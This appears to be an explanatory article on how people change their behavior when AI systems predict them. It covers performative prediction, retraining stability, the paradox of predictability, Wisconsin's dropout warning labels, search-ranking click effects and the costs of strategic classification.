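# How People Change Their Behavior Once They Know an AI Is Predicting Them

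## Being predicted by an AI and knowing it

When people learn that an AI system is predicting them, some of them change what they do, which can make the prediction less accurate or more accurate. Suppose an employer asks a job applicant to record answers to a few questions and tells her that software will score the recording. She had planned to tell a funny story about a project that went wrong. Now she drops it, speaks more slowly and uses some phrases from the job advertisement because she thinks they will raise her score. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether these changes make the score a worse guide to how she would do the job, since the story might have revealed a great deal about her or nothing.

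The software here is a predictor, which is any system that outputs a guess about what a person will do or is like. Its inputs are features, which are single observed facts about the person, such as how fast she talks. A decision rule is the formula that turns her observed behavior into a score, a payment or a verdict. Adaptation is any change in her behavior caused by knowing or believing that a predictor is in use. The belief doesn't have to be true, since she would still have dropped the story if the invitation were wrong and a recruiter watched every recording.

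Predictions can change people's lives even when people don't adapt to them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a borrower as risky. The bank charges a higher rate, which pushes the borrower into default. This prediction is self-fulfilling because it made its own outcome more likely. In the paper's hospital example, a model flags a patient as likely to return soon, the staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction is self-defeating. Neither the borrower nor the patient needs to know about the model for this to happen. Both cases are examples of performative prediction, the wider class of predictions that change the outcomes or data they are about. The patient adapts if she learns that high-risk people get extra care and exaggerates her symptoms at the discharge interview.

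### What a person can know

A person may know that a predictor exists, how it works, or what it predicted, and each kind of knowledge allows different behavior. An applicant who knows only that software will score her has to guess what counts. If the employer tells her how the decision rule works, which is called disclosure, she can tailor her application to it. If the employer tells her what the software predicted, such as that she will probably leave within a year, she can try to live up to the prediction or prove it wrong. People often have one kind of knowledge without the others. Many know their credit score but couldn't reconstruct the formula, and someone can study a published formula without ever seeing a result.

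In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew a coarser distinction between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can alter them (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). People learn from a public forecast that it exists and what it predicts, but usually not how the forecaster arrived at it, which is the useful part for an applicant who wants a higher score.

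Being predicted also differs from being watched, judged or advised. A security camera whose footage nobody analyzes only watches people, a teacher who marks an essay judges it, and a friend who recommends a route gives advice. In practice, these usually occur together, because prediction requires records of behavior and organizations seldom pay for a prediction about a person unless they mean to act on it. A job applicant may face a camera, a prediction about her future work and a decision about her income in one afternoon. Changes in her behavior may therefore not be responses to the prediction, since the camera may be what makes her stiffen and the salary is probably the reason if she rehearses for a week.

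To isolate the effect of the software, a researcher would have to keep the camera and the stakes the same and vary only who or what the applicants believe is scoring them. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of being predicted, because a human recruiter who watches the recording is also predicting how the applicant would perform.

*NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for which one volunteer wore camera glasses for 795.5 hours over 126 days. Language models then tried to forecast the volunteer's next actions from the record. The volunteer knew about the camera, but the models worked from finished recordings, so no forecast could affect the day it was about. Meng and colleagues have in mind a use in which it could. The wearer would get a message in the morning predicting that they will probably start work in the afternoon, get distracted by the phone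 and resume in the evening. Such a message is both a prediction and, fairly plainly, a nudge to do better.

### Five responses

Gaming means changing the measured features without changing the quality they stand for, as when a job applicant recites phrases about teamwork but remains hard to work with. Improvement, the honest alternative, means changing the quality itself, which changes the features too. Guessing at the criteria means acting on one's own theory of what the system rewards when nobody has explained the rule, and job-interview experiments have begun to measure this. Conforming and defying are responses to the prediction, or to what the person imagines it to be. For example, an applicant who hears that she will probably quit may start looking for another job, or may stay for years out of stubbornness. Teaching means behaving now so that a system that learns will act differently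 later, as when a viewer skips a video he would enjoy to keep similar ones out of his feed. Hiding means depriving the predictor of good data by withholding records or acting erratically.

These responses can overlap. An applicant who guesses that eye contact counts, and so stares into the lens for twenty minutes, is both guessing and gaming. The responses are still worth distinguishing because they damage or help a predictor in different ways. Gaming breaks the link between a feature and the quality it is supposed to indicate, while hiding removes the feature. Conforming makes the prediction come true, so the predictor's track record will overstate its predictive ability.

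### What it means for accuracy to fall

Developers usually test a predictor on past data, collected before anyone used it. An employer cares about its error after deployment, on people living with the system. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that standard machine learning assumes that deploying a model does not change the data, in which case error on past data and error after deployment would differ only by chance. If people respond to the predictions, error after deployment can be higher or lower. When a traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click.

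Economists described the general problem long before machine learning made it common. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more briefly, as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In what is now called the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot forecast the effects of a new policy from relationships they estimated under an old one. Those relationships depend on what people expected at the time, and people revise their expectations when the policy changes.

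A predictor can also lose its calibration but still rank people accurately. It is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and it ranks accurately if people with higher scores turn out better. Suppose coaching raises every applicant's score by ten points without improving their work. The ranking stays the same, so an employer who always hires the top twenty still hires the same people. But an employer who hires everyone above 70 starts hiring people who would have scored 61 without coaching. If only half the applicants hear about the coaching, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

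A predictor's accuracy can fall after people learn about it for reasons other than adaptation. Suppose a predictor was right about 80% of past job applicants and is right about 72% of new ones, all of whom know about it. Adaptation could explain the drop, but the job market may also have changed, or the model may have fitted quirks of the old data. Fybish and Susnjak call shifts that come from outside the model exogenous, and give the example of a hospital whose patients are getting older. The employer's records are also incomplete, because they cover the later work only of people it hired, just as a bank that uses a model to approve loans learns about repayment only on the loans it approved. Isolating the effect of knowing about the predictor requires a group of similar people whom the same predictor scores in the same months and who don't know about it. An employer that notifies every applicant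 has no such group, and can't make up for it by collecting more data on notified applicants.

### How well AI systems predict individuals

Companies already pay for predictions of individuals. Simile, a startup whose customers survey AI "twins" of real consumers, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The accuracy of such predictions depends a good deal on the questions asked and on how accuracy is measured.

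*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. Its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. Given both the interviews and the surveys, the model matched 72.8% of participants' withheld answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes. Given only demographic facts, it matched 60.4%, hardly better than the 59.3% achieved by always picking the most common answer. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later, so the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's demographics-only accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

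The rich information did not make predictions more accurate in economic games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with the rich information and 0.27 without it. In this part of the study, participants' choices had financial consequences, and in that respect the games resemble the applicant's interview more than the questionnaire does.

Training a model specifically to predict people also improves its accuracy. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Averaged over 29 domains, Chiron predicted 50.4% of people's withheld answers, compared with between 39% and 42% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On four domains excluded from its prediction training, Chiron's accuracy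 fell to 39.1%, still higher than the other models' accuracy. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues, because the questions and the number of possible answers differ. Ye and colleagues restrict Chiron to scientific research and rule out its use for high-stakes automated decisions in hiring.

*AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a Science News article from September 2026, reported on a large test of digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about one person and told to answer as that person. The study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), built the twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. It then put new questions to 1,784 people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. It scored accuracy as 1 minus the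 average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap measured as a share of the scale.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Compared with fourteen demographic facts, five hundred answers barely improved the model's accuracy and modestly improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model that knows more predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but the second puts the two people in the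 right order. The correlation never exceeded 0.232 in any version Peng and colleagues tried, including those with other language models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Their results may differ from those of Park and colleagues partly because the models are more than a year apart, and partly because Peng and colleagues wrote many of the questions specifically for their study.

A predictor that guesses close to the middle for everyone can also have a low average error while failing on unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models read Facebook users' posts and then fill in a personality questionnaire as those users. The models did better on people near the middle of each trait, and their predictions for people at the extremes were often too close to the middle. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern, with digital twins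 varying less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

In all of these tests, participants answered without seeing the model's prediction and had nothing to gain from influencing it. The results therefore can't be assumed to apply to a job applicant who knows about the software and wants the job. Predictions may also be less accurate for applicants who adapt to the software, because models are worse at predicting how people will change in response to new information. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer what a person currently believed about a policy and how that person's view would shift under a new condition, such as keeping surveillance footage for only two days. GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored about 75% on current beliefs and 63% on the shifts, while people who retook the test two weeks later matched their own earlier answers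 about 85% of the time on both.

Asking the twins how their humans would adapt doesn't solve this problem. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins were more likely than their humans to report choosing online content strategically to influence later recommendations. They also gave answers more favorable to hiring by algorithm. An employer that tested its scored interview on twins of its applicants would probably see more strategic behavior and fewer objections than it would from the applicants themselves.

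## Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their actions would change the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern thought this difficulty separated social events from natural ones. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast of a slump may lead firms to cut their orders, which brings the slump on, or lead a government to spend more, which prevents it.

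In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed how forecasts of human behavior could be reliable even when made public. Their work answered Morgenstern's objection, which implied that forecasters could be reliable only if they kept their forecasts to themselves.

### Forecasts that survive publication

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for the reaction. Suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters feel sorry for the expected loser, so the candidate loses 0.2 points for every point the published forecast is above 50%. If a newspaper prints 56%, the candidate gets 54.8% and the newspaper is wrong. If it prints 55%, the candidate loses one point and gets 55%.

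A self-consistent forecast always exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Let R(p) be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast p, with both expressed as shares between 0 and 1. The gap R(p) − p is then zero or positive when p is 0, and zero or negative when p is 1. Because the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for at least one p, and that forecast comes true when published. Grunberg and Modigliani used this argument for prices, and Simon used it for elections, in which some voters favor the underdog and others join the bandwagon.

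There may be more than one such forecast. If the bandwagon effect is strong enough, either a forecast of 30% or one of 70% could come true if published, so the newspaper would effectively choose the winner. The argument also doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know R, and forecasters usually don't. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that self-consistent forecasts exist but did not show how to find them efficiently.

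### Stable models and optimal models

The 1954 papers dealt with a single public number, such as a price or a vote share. A bank's model makes a separate prediction about every borrower, and both the borrowers' features and their repayments may change in response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory for such models in *Performative Prediction*. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it applies to statements like "I promise", which make a promise rather than describe one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

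The theory's main device is the distribution map, D. If θ is a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, then D(θ) is the population of features and outcomes that results from using that model. The basic theory drops the usual assumption that D(θ) is the same for every θ, but it still assumes that the result doesn't depend on which models were used before. If a bank uses a model, replaces it and later brings it back, the theory assumes that borrowers will react exactly as they did the first time. Real borrowers may have learned something in between, and researchers have since developed versions that allow for this.

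A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about a person with data z. Performative risk is a model's average loss on the population that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over people z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. The bank checks for stability by holding the population fixed at D(θ) and asking whether another model would fit it better, but to check for optimality it has to judge each alternative model on the population that model would produce.

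An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows how the two can differ. A bank lends to equal numbers of two kinds of borrower. On identical terms, 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second would repay. The bank gives better terms to people it expects to repay, and better terms make repayment easier. The first kind's repayment rate rises by two percentage points for every ten points the bank's prediction for them is above 50%, and the second kind's rate falls by two points for every ten points the prediction for them is below 50%.

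| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from identical terms | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The most accurate model here is miscalibrated because it exaggerates the difference between the two groups. This pushes their repayment rates toward 0% and 100%, where individual outcomes are easier to predict, and that improves accuracy more than being off by about seven points reduces it. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to give the second group worse terms than its records justify, which is a simple case of a predictor becoming more accurate by influencing people's behavior.

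The bank would have trouble discovering this from its own records. While it uses the stable model, it sees repayment rates of 75% and 25% every year, exactly as predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models generate never provide evidence against them.

### When retraining settles down

The usual remedy for changing data is to retrain the model on newer data. In the theory, each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the population that the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, but retraining that starts from a different model may never reach it.

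Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three assumptions. Two of them concern the loss. It must be strongly convex, which means that on any fixed data it curves upward at a rate of at least γ as the parameters move away from their best values, so there is one best model and models far from it are clearly worse. The loss must also be smooth, which means that if a person's data change by some distance, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β times that distance. Small changes in the data therefore can't abruptly redirect training.

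The remaining assumption limits how strongly people react. Changing the model's parameters by a distance d must move the population by at most εd. The distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that people's data points would have to move to turn one population into the other. Retraining is certain to converge if ε is less than γ/β.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, their populations differ by at most εd, and the slopes of the loss on those populations differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the models that best fit the two populations are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds bring any model about a thousand times closer to the stable one.

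The simplest case has no features and only one number to predict. Suppose a school announces a forecast θ of its pupils' average result, in points above the national average, and the actual average is 10 + eθ, where e measures how the pupils react to the forecast. If e is 0.5, a high forecast encourages them, and each extra point in the forecast raises the average by half a point. If e is −1.2, a high forecast makes them complacent, and each extra point lowers the average by 1.2 points. The school measures its error by the squared difference between forecast and result, so the best forecast for any year's data is that year's average. Retraining therefore means announcing last year's average as this year's forecast.

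| Forecast | e = 0.5 | e = −1.2 | e = −1.2, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Year 2 | 15 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Year 3 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 4.55 |
| Year 4 | 18.75 | −4.88 | 4.545 |
| In the long run | tends to 20 | swings ever more widely | tends to about 4.55 |

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the theorem covers values of e between −1 and 1. With encouraged pupils, the forecasts approach 20, and a forecast of 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With complacent pupils, each forecast misses by more than the one before, in the opposite direction. A self-consistent forecast still exists in this case, at 10/2.2, or about 4.55. If the school announced that forecast, the pupils' average would match it.

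The last column shows that the retraining procedure causes the failure. A school that moves its forecast only halfway toward the latest result gets close to 4.55 within three years, even though the pupils react as strongly as before. The pupils follow a fixed rule, but the school's overcorrection produces swings in the middle column that could make the pupils seem unpredictable.

In this example, the stable forecast is also the optimal one, as long as the announcement moves the average without changing how widely pupils' results vary. The bank's two models differed because repayment is a yes-or-no outcome, and such outcomes vary less as their probability approaches 0% or 100%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that, in general, stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss can change as a person's data change. When people react weakly, a stable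 model is therefore close to the optimal one.

Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is a straight line in the parameter instead of a curve, so the best model is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly people react. If a developer has data on only some of the population, the number of people the guarantee requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper also tested retraining in a simulation that used real credit records but relied on a formula for how applicants would change their features to look like safer borrowers. The simulation can show how retraining behaves under that formula, but not whether applicants follow it.

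Many organizations also break the assumption of mild reactions by using cutoffs to act on predictions. If a school counselor helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 78%, a drop from 78.1% to 77.9% determines whether a pupil gets help. Because the outcome jumps at the cutoff, neither the retraining theorem nor the continuity argument of 1954 applies.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

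Perdomo proved in 2025 that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated after people react to them. This holds however outcomes depend on the forecasts, even if the dependence is discontinuous. The result covers cases where forecasts affect outcomes but not the features used to make the forecasts. For instance, a prediction of heart disease may change a patient's treatment but not how much the patient smoked in the past.

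Perdomo defines calibration by a collection of tests. Each test multiplies every forecast error by a weight that depends on the person's features and forecast, then checks that the average is close to zero. If everyone has the same weight, the test checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which was the only requirement in the 1954 papers. If only smokers with forecasts near 70% have nonzero weight, the test checks that about 70% of them fall ill. Forecasts that pass many such tests are calibrated within many groups as well as overall.

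One algorithm that finds such forecasts, K29, dates from 2005. For each new person, it adds up its past errors for every forecast it could make, usually giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one. A positive total at 60% means that comparable forecasts have been too low. The algorithm picks a forecast at which the total is zero, or goes to 0% or 100% if there isn't one. Whatever the person then does, the new error can't reinforce the old ones, so the algorithm keeps errors from building up in one direction without a model of how people react.

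Running the algorithm on n people produces n slightly different forecasting rules, and the final forecaster picks one at random for each new person. The upper limit on its test error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n. With ten tests and a million people, for example, Perdomo's formula gives a 95% probability that the error on every test is at most about 0.012.

Calibration is a weak achievement when forecasts affect outcomes, so this result refutes Morgenstern less than it seems to. If a man does whatever the forecast says, he goes to the gym with a probability of 30% when he hears 30% and 90% when he hears 90%, so every forecast about him is calibrated. A forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell on any given day whether he will go, while one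 who always says 100% is right every day only because the man follows the forecast.

His sister does the opposite. She goes to the gym if the forecast is 50% or less and stays at home if it is higher. No fixed forecast about her is calibrated. If a forecaster retrains on her behavior, the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100% and are wrong every time. The forecaster does best by choosing at random each day between, say, 49% and 51%. She goes when she hears 49% and stays at home when she hears 51%, so over a year the forecasts average about 50% and she goes on about half the days.

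Whether those forecasts count as calibrated depends on how finely the test sorts them. A test that groups everything between 45% and 55% detects no problem, but one that separates 49% from 51% shows that the event happened every time after the lower forecast and never after the higher one, which is about as badly calibrated as two such forecasts can be. Perdomo's proof for jumping reactions covers only tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast. These tests treat two very close forecasts almost alike, and the forecaster can always move them closer. The paper's introduction overstates the result as covering all bounded tests, since a test that separates the two forecasts is bounded and would detect the miscalibration.

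When forecasts are near 50%, the brother's and sister's records are almost identical, each with a squared error of about 0.25. A different forecast could have reduced the brother's error to zero, but no forecast the sister hears can appreciably reduce hers. Nobody can tell from the record which sibling is being predicted without sorting the forecasts finely or trying a very different one.

In Perdomo's example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test, with a squared error of about 0.25. If the forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the squared error would be 0.01. Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable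 set of tests are performatively stable, meaning that they are the best fit to the data they produce. Performatively stable forecasts can therefore still be about the worst available.

### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers call the sister's case the paradox of predictability. It drew attention in the 1960s because it seemed to bear on free will. If the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a being that knew the laws and the present state of the world should be able to predict what anyone will do. But Ismael (2016) observes in *The Paradox of Predictability* that most people think they could decide to act against any prediction they heard, and that nothing would stop them.

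Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe a predictor that must announce at a set time whether a woman will vote yes or no in a later referendum. For the prediction to be correct, the announcement P must equal her action A. But she hears the announcement and always votes the opposite way, so A = not-P. A correct announcement would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible.

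More knowledge or a faster computer wouldn't help. The predictor could work out that it will announce "no" by default and that the woman will therefore vote yes, but it couldn't announce this without changing her vote. The argument doesn't depend on free will. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a simple program could take the woman's place, printing 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. An observer outside the universe could predict both the announcement and the vote, because the observer's prediction would never reach her.

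Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device that receives a prediction of whether it will turn on its red or green light, then turns on the other. Dorst compares this to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given such a program, one could write another that runs it to get a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. Dorst doesn't think the paradox is a true contradiction, because a perfect predictor and a working device of this kind can't meet under these conditions. Why they can't is still disputed, and Dorst argues that the answer lies in what laws of nature are. With human behavior, the paradox arises only if the prediction reaches the person in time and the person reliably defies it, so a forecaster can avoid it by sealing the prediction in an envelope.

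Even if everyone in a crowd is contrary, a forecaster may be able to publish an accurate forecast of the total when accurate published forecasts for each person are impossible. Suppose a bar announces what share of its thousand regulars will come on Friday. Each regular dislikes crowds and comes only if the forecast is below a personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the bar forecasts 20%, about 80% come, and if it forecasts 80%, about 20% come. But if it forecasts 50%, about 50% come and the forecast is accurate. Because the regulars switch at different forecasts, total attendance changes almost continuously as the forecast changes, so the argument of 1954 applies again.

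### Measured effects in schools and search engines

Past data often can't show how much predictions change outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain why in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. If borrowers predicted to be high-risk default more often, the prediction may have caused some of the defaults, or the borrowers' finances may explain them all. The data can't separate these explanations because it includes no borrowers with the same features but a different prediction.

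Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify conditions under which a researcher can separate the two explanations. One is that the system adds some randomness to its predictions, so that similar people receive different ones. Another is that the predictions come in a few categories, so that two people on either side of a boundary have nearly the same features but different labels. It can also be enough for the model to be more complicated than the true relationship between features and outcomes, because its predictions then vary in ways that the features alone can't explain. All these cases require a record of the predictions along with the features and outcomes.

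They also worked out what happens if a developer ignores the effect when replacing the old model. Suppose each point in the prediction moves the outcome by 0.3 points, and the new model's predictions differ from the old model's by ten points for a typical person. The new model, if trained on data from the old system, will then be off by about three points for that person. The added squared error grows with the square of the effect per point and the square of the difference between the two models' predictions, so it is small after a minor update and large after a complete redesign.

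Wisconsin's risk categories made such a comparison possible. The state's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It used more than 40 features, such as test scores and family income, to estimate each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labeled the pupil's risk low, moderate or high, and the state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils.

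The labels predicted graduation well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To test whether the labels themselves affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils with scores just on either side of a boundary between risk levels. These pupils are almost alike, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. A high-risk label is meant to get the pupil help, so it should make the prediction less likely to come true.

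| Change in label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| From low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| From moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

An increase of 4.8 points would matter, since it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimates also describe only pupils near the boundaries, and pupils with much lower scores might respond differently to the same help.

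The system's scores were too pessimistic throughout. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for the others. Successfully helping flagged pupils would make the scores look too pessimistic, but the 45-point gap for white pupils is far larger than the estimated effect of a label, so most of the pessimism probably has another cause. The scores still ranked pupils well enough to decide whom to help first within each group, but across groups they would have prioritized white pupils for help over equally at-risk classmates.

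Any effect the labels had most likely came through counselors and administrators, since they were the ones who looked up the predictions. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a Black student from Wisconsin recalls that a lot of students were surprised to learn about the system from news coverage, and adds that the words "high risk" don't motivate anyone to graduate. If students had routinely seen their own labels, the effect might have been larger, smaller or in the other direction, but the Wisconsin data can't show which.

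The evidence from online search is much clearer. A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of which results people will want, and people tend to click on what they see first. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this tendency with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, making about 57,000 queries. Google's top result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when the extension moved it down two. When the extension combined the lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%.

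Advertisements show a similar pattern. In earlier data that *Performative Power* (2022) draws on, an advertisement in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have in the second, a difference equal to 21% of the second slot's average click rate.

Clicks alone therefore can't show how well a search engine ranks its results. When the top result gets the most clicks, the engine may have predicted well, but much of that success comes from the result's position. An engine that retrains on its clicks without correcting for position will tend to confirm its earlier choices. This can happen without adaptation, since people can click on the top result without knowing that anything is predicting them.

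Few organizations have comparable figures for their own systems. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works, concluded that practitioners lack a straightforward way to assess how strongly a model affects what it predicts, and proposed a framework for doing so. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer can test whether a model is stable with data from that model's own deployment. Certifying that it is optimal is harder, because the developer would have to know how people would react to every other model, including those nobody has used. The developer can estimate those reactions from a few deployments, but errors in the estimate carry over into the choice of model.

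## Gaming a decision rule and improving to meet it

In the theory of performative prediction, the distribution map describes how a population changes under each model, but it doesn't explain why anyone changes. Strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response, assumes that people do this because they want a better verdict and will give something up to get it.

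*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a school that uses the number of books in applicants' homes to predict who will succeed. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could fill an attic with unread books, which would raise the count without making their children better students.

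### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game in which an institution first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person then sees the rule and decides whether to change their features. Changing from natural features x to new features x′ has a manipulation cost c(x, x′). A person who values acceptance at v finds the lowest-cost x′ that the rule accepts, changes to it if the cost is less than v, and otherwise keeps x. This choice is the person's best response. The institution wants to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their natural features, so every change counts as gaming.

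Economists call a game a Stackelberg game when one side commits first. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer with one of the first uses of such games for classifiers, in 2011 work on spam filters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a performatively optimal model is the institution's best first move in such a game.

A test with one feature shows how gaming works. A thousand applicants have natural scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Each extra point takes one unit of effort, and applicants will put in up to 10 units to pass. If the pass mark is 50, everyone between 40 and 50 moves up to 50 and passes. If the mark is 60, only people who start at 50 or above pass.

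| Pass mark | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail | Effort by unqualified people | Effort by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 55 | 50 | 0 | 375 | 125 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 65 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 500 |

A mark of 60 sorts the applicants perfectly, but they put in a total of 500 units of effort whatever the mark. Raising the mark only shifts that effort to qualified people, who must now work to prove what their natural scores would have shown. The institution also can no longer rank those who started between 50 and 60, because they all now score exactly 60.

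When a rule uses several features, the institution also has to decide how much weight to give each one. Hardt and colleagues found a simple answer for linear costs, where each profile has a total price and changing profiles costs only the difference in price. A family with a $500 piano could then exchange it for $500 worth of books at no cost, so a rule that rewards books but not pianos can't separate the two kinds of household. The institution therefore loses nothing by scoring people on the total price of their profile, and it only has to find the best cutoff, as in the test example. If costs can take any form, finding even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a more structured special case of performative prediction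 and also describes the search for the best rule as intractable.

An institution rarely knows exactly how hard it is for people to change the features it judges them on. To see how much this matters, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Half of the posts were spam. The researchers assigned a rough difficulty to changing each of 15 features. Removing a link loses a spammer revenue, for instance, while changing the number of words takes almost no effort. They then simulated spammers for whom the true difficulties differed from the assumed ones. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the assumptions were far from correct and the spammers gamed only a little. The posts were real, but the gaming was simulated with the best-response formula, so the test supports the method only for spammers who behave roughly that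 way.

### The burden on honest people

Early researchers in strategic classification judged rules by their accuracy for the institution. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) added a measure of the burden on qualified people. A rule's social burden is the minimum cost of being accepted, averaged over all qualified people. In the test example, it is 0 with a pass mark of 50, 0.25 units with 55, and 1 unit with 60.

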